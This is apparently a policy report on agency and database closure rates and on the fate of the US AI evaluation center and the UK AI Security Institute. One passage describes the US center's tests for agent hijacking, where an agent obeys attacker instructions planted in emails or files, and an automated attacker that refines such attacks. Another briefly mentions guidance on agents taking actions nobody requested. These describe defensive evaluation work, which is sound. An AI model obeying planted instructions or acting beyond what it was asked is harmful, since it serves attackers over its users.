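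The same gift would be harder to defend at TREC, where human judgment decides which answers are correct. A donor that helped write the assessors' instructions could change the scores without altering any data. In a track where systems write news reports, for example, a rule that gave more credit for length would help a company whose chatbot writes long answers, and the assessors could apply it honestly without knowing whom it favored.

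## How often public agencies and research databases close, and what predicts it

Case studies of bodies that lost their funding cannot show what causes such losses, because they leave out the bodies that kept theirs. Suppose eight of ten closed bodies had no founding statute. If eight in ten surviving bodies also had none, the comparison gives no evidence that a statute protects a body. The government stopped funding both OTA, which had a statute, and the biological data service NBII, which did not.

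People who rely on memory make the opposite error. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that people believe government programs are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and overlook the boring ones that did not last. Researchers can avoid both errors by listing every body of a certain kind, open or closed, and tracking them all over time.

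### Why two counts of US agencies disagree

Herbert Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 no longer existed 50 years later.

A simple formula turns this into a yearly closure rate. If a share *q* of bodies closes each year, then (1 − *q*) of them remain after one year and (1 − *q*)^*t* after *t* years. Setting the second expression equal to *S*, the share that survived, gives

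*q* = 1 − *S*^(1/*t*).

Of Kaufman's 175 agencies, 148 were still running after 50 years. With *S* = 148/175 = 0.846 and *t* = 50, the annual closure rate *q* is about 0.0033, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, about half of a group of agencies would still be running after 200 years.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) examined 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and got a very different result from Kaufman's. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly also gives 59 percent, although Lewis's own article says 62. The formula does not fit these agencies directly because they started in different years, but dividing the 251 closures by the agencies' combined 6,550 years of existence gives a closure rate of 3.8 percent a year, more than eleven times Kaufman's. After 50 years, about 85 percent of agencies would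 survive at Kaufman's rate and about 14 percent at Lewis's.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era jobs program for unemployed young men, ran from 1933 to 1942, so it appears in neither of his two lists. Lists made on a single date overrepresent long-lived bodies. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year that last five years each, and one a year that lasts 50. On any given day it has 50 of each kind, so the short-lived ones make up half the list, although they were ten out of every eleven founded. Kaufman also covered only agencies within executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones, and many of them performed core tasks of the state.

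Kaufman and Lewis also defined death differently. For Kaufman, an organization died only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared. Lewis relied on the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists terminated agencies. He ignored simple name changes and moves of a whole agency, but if the name, location and functions all changed, he counted a death even when the staff stayed. In 1949, for example, the National Archives moved into another agency, changed its name slightly and took on new duties over federal records. Lewis treated the result as a new agency, but Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, treated it as the old one because it had the same leader, building and staff.

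Boin and colleagues followed the 63 federal organizations that began during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and were listed in the same directory. Sixteen still existed in 2007. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalyzed Lewis's list after removing agencies that were meant to be temporary and correcting some errors.

| Study | Bodies followed | Closed | Closures per year |
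|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 | 2.5% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 created 1946–1997 | 227 by 1997 | 3.6% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 251 by 1997 | 3.8% |

Studies that follow agencies from their creation find broadly similar closure rates, so Kaufman's rate is the outlier. Users lose a service much less often than agencies close because, as Lewis notes, the government usually moves a closed agency's functions to another agency.

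Programs can also end while the agency that runs them continues. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that terminations and restructurings of federal programs were common. According to Patashnik's summary of their result, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each year of its first decade. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programs would last ten years unchanged.

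### The dangerous years

Theories of agency design suggest that an agency's risk of closure rises as the politicians who created and protected it leave office. Political scientists used to assume that the risk was highest at the start and fell steadily as the agency gathered clients and allies who would defend it.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure rises and then falls as an agency ages. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare and visible failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until its record looks bad enough to justify both the expense and giving up the chance to see more evidence. The risk is low at first because a new agency has had little time to fail, and it falls later because an agency that has run for decades without a serious failure has probably shown that it is reliable.

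Their data fit this pattern, with the risk peaking when an agency was about five years old. They fitted a curve that could either fall steadily or rise and then fall, depending on one parameter. A value below 1 meant a rise and then a fall, and they estimated 0.74 (standard error 0.05). In a looser test, they estimated the risk separately for each year of age and found the highest values in years 2 and 5. The later fall is better established than the early rise, because in this test the risk at several later ages was clearly lower than in year 5, while the difference between years 1 and 5 was only borderline (*p*-value of about 0.10).

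Whether learning from failure explains the pattern is less certain. Carpenter and Lewis did not collect data on scandals or disasters, so they could not check whether closures followed them. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied British executive agencies, the units that carry out much of a department's practical work, between 1989 and 2012. It found no link between missing performance targets and closure, and the replacements performed no better than the closed agencies. These findings count against the idea that politicians close agencies because they have learned that the agencies work badly. They do not refute the model, because it concerns failures that make the news, and missed targets rarely do.

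### Statutes, independence and money of one's own

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action. One likely reason is that a president or department head can undo an executive order but normally needs Congress to repeal a law. Statutory agencies may also find it easier to win support from the committees that authorize and fund them.

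Other studies found less evidence that a founding statute helps an organization survive. Kaufman found no difference in survival between organizations with and without one. In Boin and colleagues' sample, organizations created by law lasted 36.9 years on average and the rest 22.8, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of a founding law after controlling for other features of the organizations.

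An agency gets a statute only if a majority in Congress wants one, and that support might have protected the agency even without the statute. Lewis's estimate therefore probably exaggerates what an existing agency would gain from a law that recognized it without making Congress more willing to fund it. OTA had a statute and is still one of the 251 deaths in Lewis's data.

Independence seems to help some agencies and harm others, depending on their age. The 27 New Deal organizations outside any larger body lasted 35.9 years on average, compared with 22.8 for the 36 inside one. But Boin and colleagues estimated that independence raised the risk at first and lowered it later. In one of their models, the risk for an independent organization, relative to one inside a host, is

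exp(1.987 − 1.171 ln *t*),

where *t* is its age in years. This equals about 7 in the first year, falls to 1 at about five and a half years, and reaches about 0.2 at 20 years. The individual values are very uncertain with only 63 organizations, but the reversal is statistically significant. A host may be able to shelter a young unit that has few friends of its own, then find it easy to absorb an older one. Boards showed a similar pattern. Organizations run by a board faced more risk than others until they were about six and a half years old, and less after that.

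James and colleagues found that executive agencies that depended less on budget appropriations had some protection from closure. The FDA's drug reviewers fit this pattern, since their fees also insulate them from the annual budget. The result does not show that adding fees would save an agency, because agencies that can charge for their work may also have users who value it more.

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Those that regulated an activity were less likely to close than the rest. The researchers had predicted this, because companies invest more readily if they trust the rules to last, and abolishing a regulator damages that trust. Bodies with substantial staffs also tended to outlast advisory committees.

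A count of closures can miss serious losses at agencies that survive, as one of their cases shows. Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to restore public confidence. According to press reports, the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing it. The agency survived but lost its responsibility for food labeling and authenticity to ministers' departments. When companies were later caught selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

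### When the other party takes over

Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, presumably because the agency's defenders then had no branch from which to block its closure. It rose most, more than tripling, when full control passed from one party to the other. Similarly, Berry and colleagues proposed that a Congress is most likely to end or cut programs created by a Congress with a very different partisan makeup.

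An organization's own founders may close it when they think its job is done. Democrats held both Congress and the presidency when 83 percent of the closures of New Deal organizations took place. More than half of the organizations closed within 12 years, before Republicans had a chance to govern. Some had been set up to relieve unemployment, which the war then ended.

Greasley and Hanretty placed British governments on a left–right scale based on their budget speeches, and found that agencies were no more likely to close under governments further from the one that founded them. This is surprising because the governing party in Britain usually controls Parliament, which should make a change of party especially dangerous for agencies. Right-wing governments did close more agencies in general.

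James and colleagues, by contrast, found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that got a lot of media attention. Both results could be right, because a new minister may want to be seen making changes even when the previous one belonged to the same party, and a measure of party distance would miss this. The two studies also covered different bodies, because Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which are closer to ministers.

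### Deficits and debt

Carpenter and Lewis found that US government agencies were less likely to be closed when money was short. Their estimates imply that an agency's risk of closure rose by roughly half when the federal budget moved $100 billion, in 1995 dollars, from deficit toward surplus. They attribute this to the initial costs of closure, since a government has to pay severance, move continuing programs elsewhere and often offer something to the agency's supporters. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary made a similar argument to Congress in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Energy Department. She said that most of its programs would continue under other names, so closure would save little and raise costs in the short term.

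Reorganization may account for part of this result. When the government has money, it may create large new agencies that absorb smaller ones, as the federal drug enforcement agency absorbed four others. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of agencies created each year, the effect of the budget balance shrank in all three of their main models and was no longer significant in one.

In Britain, agencies were more likely to close when government debt was high relative to the economy. Left-wing governments closed fewer agencies overall but responded more strongly to debt. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because debt built up over many years differs from one year's deficit, and the two systems of government differ. Neither study is a good basis for predicting a small body's survival from the national budget.

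Both studies also count only bodies that ended. Carpenter and Lewis left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because they thought these were rare. Such cases may be rare among large agencies, but NIST's vulnerability database lost much of its function this way without closing. A deficit could lead a government to shrink many technical bodies but close very few.

### Do expiry dates and sunset reviews close agencies?

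A sunset clause, which sets an expiry date for an organization, does not reliably end it. Eleven of the 63 New Deal organizations had one. They lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the others, but Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having a clause and closing early. They suggest that a clause may even protect an organization for a while, because critics see no point in attacking one that is due to close. Staff also have a strong reason to prove their worth before the deadline.

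Eleven cases are too few to show that sunset clauses have no effect. The estimate is compatible with anything from about a 30 percent lower risk of closure to four times the risk. In Lewis's larger sample, agencies designed to be temporary were nearly four times as likely to close in a given year as the rest. But many of the temporary agencies had a limited job to do, so they might have closed even if the law had set no end date.

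Several US states use sunset laws more systematically. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and dozens of other states followed. The legislature usually reviews each agency before deciding whether to renew it. Texas has one of the most active systems. Since 1977 its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright, less than one a year, and closed about 50 others while moving their work elsewhere. It has renewed most of the agencies it reviewed, often after changing how they operate. Sunset reviews therefore seem to reform agencies much more often than they close them, although the prospect of a review might also lead to improvements that these figures don't include.

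### Research databases

Research databases seem to close more often than agencies. *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed up 326 databases from a 1997 directory. Eighteen years later, about 62 percent were dead, 14 percent survived only as archives and 23 percent were still active.

The yearly closure rate depends on how archived databases are counted. If they count as survivors, 38 percent of the databases survived, and the formula gives 1 − 0.38^(1/18), or about 5 percent a year. This rate is more relevant to somebody checking an old result. If only active databases count, the rate is about 8 percent, which is more relevant to a scientist who needs current data. Both rates may be too high for a large public resource, since in the 1990s a small academic group could put a database online without any plan to maintain it.

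In *Disappearing Repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) found that 191 research data repositories listed in re3data, an international registry, had shut down, about 6 percent of the total. This percentage is not comparable with the much higher one from Attwood and colleagues, because they followed one group for 18 years, whereas the registry kept adding new repositories that had had little time to close. The closed repositories had a median age of 12 years, so many had outlasted several ordinary research grants.

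The repositories closed for various reasons, and their data did not always disappear. Strecker and colleagues found that 44 percent had moved their data to another repository and 12 percent still offered limited access. At least two in five did neither. Moving the data does not secure it permanently, because the new host can also close.

### The small units missing from these counts

Most AI evaluation bodies are units inside a larger department or institute, and the studies of agencies often leave out such units. Lewis excluded advisory bodies, educational and research institutions, and any office or program too small to appear in the government directory. He left out even the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Institute of Mental Health, which are far larger than an AI evaluation office. Boin and colleagues included 36 organizations housed within another, but only those large enough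 to be listed in the directory. The British studies covered bodies with a formal status that a team within a department may lack.

It is hard to predict whether the missing units would close more or less often. A host can usually close a small unit without asking the legislature, which suggests they would close more often. Lewis expected small agencies to be easier to end, but in his main results, having a separate budget line made no clear difference to whether an agency survived. A unit inside a host might attract fewer enemies, which would make closure less likely.

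No directory records when such units close, so someone would have to reconstruct their history from organization charts, budgets and staff lists. Until then, the available rates suggest that over five years about 2 percent of bodies would close at Kaufman's rate, 18 percent at Lewis's, and 24 to 33 percent at the rates for biological databases. Kaufman's rate is the least suitable comparison for a new unit, since his agencies already existed in 1923 and many were well past the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the most closures.

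## The US government's AI evaluation center since 2023

Counts of agency closures leave out small units like the US center. Since 2023 it has had three names but has stayed in the same host agency, with an almost unchanged budget. In 2026 the administration fired one director within days, and the next resigned after three months. The center also stopped releasing reports on how safely AI models had performed, although no official had closed it or cut its funding.

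### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the institute was meant to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including tests of advanced models. No law created the institute; the department used NIST's existing powers to set it up for the new AI tasks that President Biden gave NIST in an executive order that October. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute could continue because Congress had separately given NIST authority to work on AI measurement and standards.

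In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. The next month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policies. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) counted over 25 that named the agency. These included maintaining tests of national security risks, checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and writing standards for secure data centers. The plan supplies no money, and a president can change it at any time.

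The center got its third name after an executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). It uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so the center's subject did not change. By October, the center's staff were publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

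| Name | Stated emphasis | Basis for the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 to June 2025 | Safety and trust; testing advanced models | NIST's general authority, plus Biden's order until January 2025 |
| CAISI, June 2025 to fall 2026 | Innovation, standards, national security, comparison with Chinese models | NIST's general authority, plus the AI Action Plan |
| CAISSI, since fall 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" | No change |

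Lewis's study of agency closures would probably have counted all three as one organization, because he ignored simple name changes and the center never left NIST. The 2025 change altered its priorities, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the two versions had "many of the same functions". He thought it was unhealthy for every new administration to build its own agency.

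### What carried over

The center's current tasks closely match the work NIST described in March, under the previous name. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers near the top, followed by evaluations of American and foreign systems. It limits the center to unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The staff are also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, a task that has little to do with testing.

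Under the agreements, a developer lets the center's staff test a model before and after release, and waives the terms of service that forbid ordinary customers to attack its safeguards. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence. It also has agreements with the British institute and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

Research agreements give the center access to tests written by other organizations. Its partners include Carnegie Mellon University, the research organization RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These partners can share private test questions with the center, which can return improved versions. More than 290 organizations also belonged to a consortium that NIST planned to "re-envision". NIST later announced that the consortium would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six groups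 working on measurement and evaluation.

The center's methods survived the first renaming as well. One of them tests for agent hijacking, which happens when an AI agent follows an attacker's instructions in an email or file it reads. The staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first results in January 2025, five months before the renaming, and released the improved test code. NIST still presented this work as the center's in March 2026.

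The staff also built an automated attacker, because standard security tests often make a model look safer than it is. The program searches for attacks that work and refines the most promising ones, and the staff measure how much searching it takes to break each model. Two models might both block 98 of the 100 known attacks on a fixed list, but if the program needs 50 attempts to find a new attack on one and 5,000 on the other, the second is much harder to hijack.

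The center chairs a federal task force on testing AI for national security. Its members include the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The task force gives the center access to specialists it could not afford to employ, such as experts on nuclear or biological weapons.

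It is less clear how much of the original staff remains. Some staff have left the center, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report published by ABC News. The center could keep its code and agreements under a new name without much effort, but a new employee would still have to learn which results to distrust.

### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some budget figures put the 2026 amount closer to $11 million. The AP report describes the center's funding as about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

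Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to a letter to appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The center's $10 million came out of the $55 million, so most of NIST's AI money went to other units. Roll Call describes the center's allocation as "up to" $10 million, so NIST could spend less on the center and still comply.

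The center's funding stayed flat while prices rose, and it had to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the center should concentrate on standards. By July his emphasis had changed. He told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", and he wanted it to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in testing and evaluation.

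Four annual amounts have come up in Washington, and only one of them is money the center has actually had.

| Annual amount | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriations for fiscal 2024–2026 | Already appropriated; the basis for current temporary funding |
| $20 million | The House Science Committee's bill | Would permit spending but not supply it |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Awaiting a full-year appropriation |
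| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment to the committee's bill | Withdrawn |

The House and Senate have not agreed on a full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027. The House bill's lower total still leaves room for the administration's request, because another $17 million for the center would be only about 0.02 percent of that total. Both parties on the House Science Committee want to give the center more money, but that committee writes policy legislation and cannot appropriate money.

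The center depends on the stopgap law that expires on December 11. If Congress extends it through February at the same rate, the center will have had between $4.1 million and $4.6 million for the first five months of the fiscal year, compared with $11.2 million at the requested level. A full-year appropriation passed in March could still supply the difference, but the center would have gone five months without the money to recruit the extra people.

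### What the House committee's bill would do

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would keep the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the June vote, still used the 2025 name in its last line, which updates a table of contents.

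The committee approved the bill unanimously, although several members thought the money was inadequate. Obernolte, its sponsor, called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want a dispute over the amount to delay the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment.

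Even the $100 million would only have authorized an appropriation. If Congress enacted the bill and appropriated nothing, the center would, like the Office of Technology Assessment, exist in law but have no money.

The bill would let Commerce hire technical experts outside the normal federal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. But it limits the secretary to 15 appointments "under this subsection". Members treated this as a limit on specially hired experts. But the same subsection also covers the center's ordinary employees, so a strict reader could argue that the limit applies to the whole staff. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap and withdrew that too.

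The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST and into another Commerce agency, or make it a separate agency. If the secretary conducts the study, two congressional committees would have to receive it within 30 days. A separate agency might get more attention and could ask for its own budget. But it would lose NIST's laboratories and reputation for neutrality, and the study of New Deal organizations found that young organizations outside a host were more likely to close than young organizations inside one.

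A sunset clause in the bill would end the section on the center five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the section would expire in January 2032, about eight months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. The bill does not address what would happen to the center after that. NIST might keep running it under its general authority, as it does now, or Commerce could treat the expiry as a reason to close it.

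The bill's rules on publication are weaker than those on hiring. The director "may" publish evaluations of AI systems but would not have to. An earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices, but the June substitute dropped that duty. Companies' information would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could not release it without their consent. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it would also let them keep embarrassing details out of reports.

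The substitute added a requirement that the center's publications go through NIST's normal internal review, as far as the director considered it practicable and appropriate. This review could make it harder for an outside official to rewrite a finding, although the director could find reasons to depart from the normal process. The center would also have to report each year on its budget, goals and measures of success, so Congress would notice more quickly if the center had stopped doing part of its job.

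### The Great American AI Act

At the January hearing, Obernolte announced a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, that would also write the center into law. By June he was leading a draft AI framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would do the same. The draft would also override many state AI laws, set safety rules for the most advanced models, monitor AI's effects on workers, and make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data.

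The two bills have different political risks. H.R. 9363 passed its committee without opposition because it does little beyond establishing a center that both parties support. It might still wait a long time for a vote, since few members would lose anything if it failed. The larger framework is more likely to get the leadership's attention, but a fight over state AI laws could block the whole package, including the uncontroversial part about the center.

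H.R. 9363 is not known to have advanced beyond the committee's vote in June, when the Obernolte–Trahan framework was still a draft. Neither was law by early December. Bills that Congress has not passed die when its term ends in early January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Lofgren's support for more money suggests that this change may help the center, but Obernolte will be in the minority and will need Democrats to bring his bill to a vote.

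### Lost directors and missing reports

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was also new to NIST, which had announced his confirmation two weeks earlier, on July 6 (NIST, 2026). He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University.

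The center's acting head, Raman, also runs all of NIST, which leaves little time for a unit that accounts for about half a percent of NIST's budget. But Raman is also one of the few people who could direct more of NIST's money to the center. H.R. 9363 would require Commerce to appoint a director within three months of enactment, but it could not stop the administration from dismissing that person soon afterward.

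AP reported on November 8 that the center had "stopped publishing its research" and that Congress had begun asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. The center had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, that spring. It also assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out on June 16, so the halt probably began in the summer.

The center still published some documents. In October it released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA. The guide gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to. The tenth is to share information publicly. On November 24, after the AP report, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people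 do things they otherwise could not. Comments are due by February 22, 2027.

The center seems to have stopped publishing findings about particular models. Guidance is a poor substitute for these findings. A university could write a good guide to testing, but it could not easily get a company's unreleased model or ask the National Security Agency to help examine it. An agency choosing an AI system also learns more from a report that compares three products than from advice on how to compare them.

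The public reports had gaps even before the halt. Anyone can download the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, so the center could test them without a company's permission. Its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements with confidentiality terms. So a reader of the center's website could learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if the staff tested both equally thoroughly.

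### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told AP that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously about conversations that were still going on, so the arrangement may not have been final. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. They have some reason to worry, because the administration has asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact and might not welcome a report showing that self-policing had failed. The center's independence has always rested on custom, although AP calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. It has no statute of its own, and whatever protection its director has against dismissal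 did not prevent the firing in April.

Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Test results are of little use unless someone with power reads them, and the White House can act on a warning much faster than NIST can. Congress apparently sees some value in such access too, since H.R. 9363 would include the director in any White House-led process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

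The bill's arrangement would be safer than an informal one. A law that lets the director send findings upward makes it public who is entitled to see them and leaves the director in charge of their content. With informal reporting, a White House official could phone to ask for a delay or a softer conclusion without Congress or the company that made the model knowing.

Funding would be some evidence that the center had gained influence, but there is little such evidence yet. The administration requested $27 million months before the new arrangement, so the request cannot be a result of it. OpenAI, whose models the center may test, had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company's interest is understandable, since a respected government test could reassure customers, but its request does not show how it would react to a damaging public report.

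Secrecy about the government's wider testing plans strengthens the critics' case. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check what role the framework gives the center, or whether another office now makes the decisions.

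### Can it keep its budget and lose its function?

Other bodies, such as NIST's vulnerability database and Britain's Food Standards Agency, have lost part of their function without closing. The same may be happening to the US center, but it serves several groups of users, and the evidence differs for each.

Federal agencies may have lost nothing, because the center could still be testing as many models as before and passing the results to its task force. An evaluation of a cyber weapon should stay secret. AI companies may also still be getting confidential results, since there are no reports that their access agreements have ended. Private testing could even have grown during the months when the public reports stopped.

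Congress and the public have lost much more. Without reports, they cannot tell whether the center found a serious danger, found nothing or ran no tests. They also cannot judge whether $10 million is too little, or whether $27 million would buy better evaluations. If the halt lasts, supporters will have trouble defending the center's budget, because published work is the best argument for funding a public tester.

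A halt of a few months does not prove that the center has lost this function for good. Small offices without a permanent head often publish late, and evaluations can take time to clear review. These explanations would become much less convincing if the center got a new director and a larger budget but went another year without publishing a report on a named model.

Congress could address the problem without waiting for H.R. 9363. Appropriators could use the committee report on the fiscal 2027 bill to tell NIST to publish an unclassified summary of each model evaluation or explain why it could not. This would cost almost nothing and would at least make the center account for the tests it keeps secret.

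## The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the international network of evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute has a large, multi-year budget, which the US center lacks, but no more legal protection than the US center has. A law gives the European Union's AI Office permanent work but reserves no income to pay for it. Both belong to an international network of evaluators that depends on its members' budgets.

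### From taskforce to institute in Britain

Britain's Conservative government, under Rishi Sunak, set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to study the most capable AI models, with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes it as the world's first government-backed body of its kind. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election.

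At the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A written statement on the UK Parliament website added that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities, and that its work did not center on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The new name therefore changed little in practice, though it made it harder for the institute to move into work on speech and bias later.

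A bigger change came in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the institute was part of. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. According to Computer Weekly, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Four months later the institute's website still named DSIT as its host.

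The institute is now much closer to the prime minister. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Burnham that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. He read out parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the institute published it that afternoon (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The US center's reports on AI models, by contrast, have stopped. But the institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and a prime minister who disliked a warning could keep it private.

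### A budget through 2030

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published the institute's planned budget for each year to March 2030.

| Financial year | Planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million |

The plan cut the budget by 9 percent in the first year and then froze it. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy 16 percent less than the institute's 2025/26 budget did. DSIT said the money was enough "to maintain current operations".

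The plan ran to 2030 because the government counts research as investment, and HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set investment budgets a year further ahead than day-to-day ones. The AI Security Institute told job applicants on its website that it had "long-term resourcing commitments", but DSIT called its figures "a guide" and said it could take money from work that was not delivering the expected results. The institute's £240 million for the four years from 2026/27 was only about 0.4 percent of DSIT's research budget, so ministers could have doubled it or ended it without much effect on anything else.

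Ministers chose to increase the UK AI Security Institute's budget. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying in which years it would arrive. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. According to ABC News, the US center's budget was already about one-eighth of the British institute's. If that comparison used the £60 million figure, an increase to £100 million would reduce the fraction to about one-thirteenth.

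The same announcement included a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits do not go to the institute, but the government will be accepting a large gift from companies whose models the institute tests. Ministers may find it awkward if the institute publishes a damaging report on one of those companies' models.

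### Staff and pay

By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). It also had access agreements with the major developers. Several of its leaders had come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The government had to depart from its usual hiring practices to recruit such people. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, has to approve exceptions for senior posts. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a process it worked out with the institute for recruiting scarce specialists. In return for the institute's extra freedom, the commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior levels. It has since extended the approach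 to other organizations.

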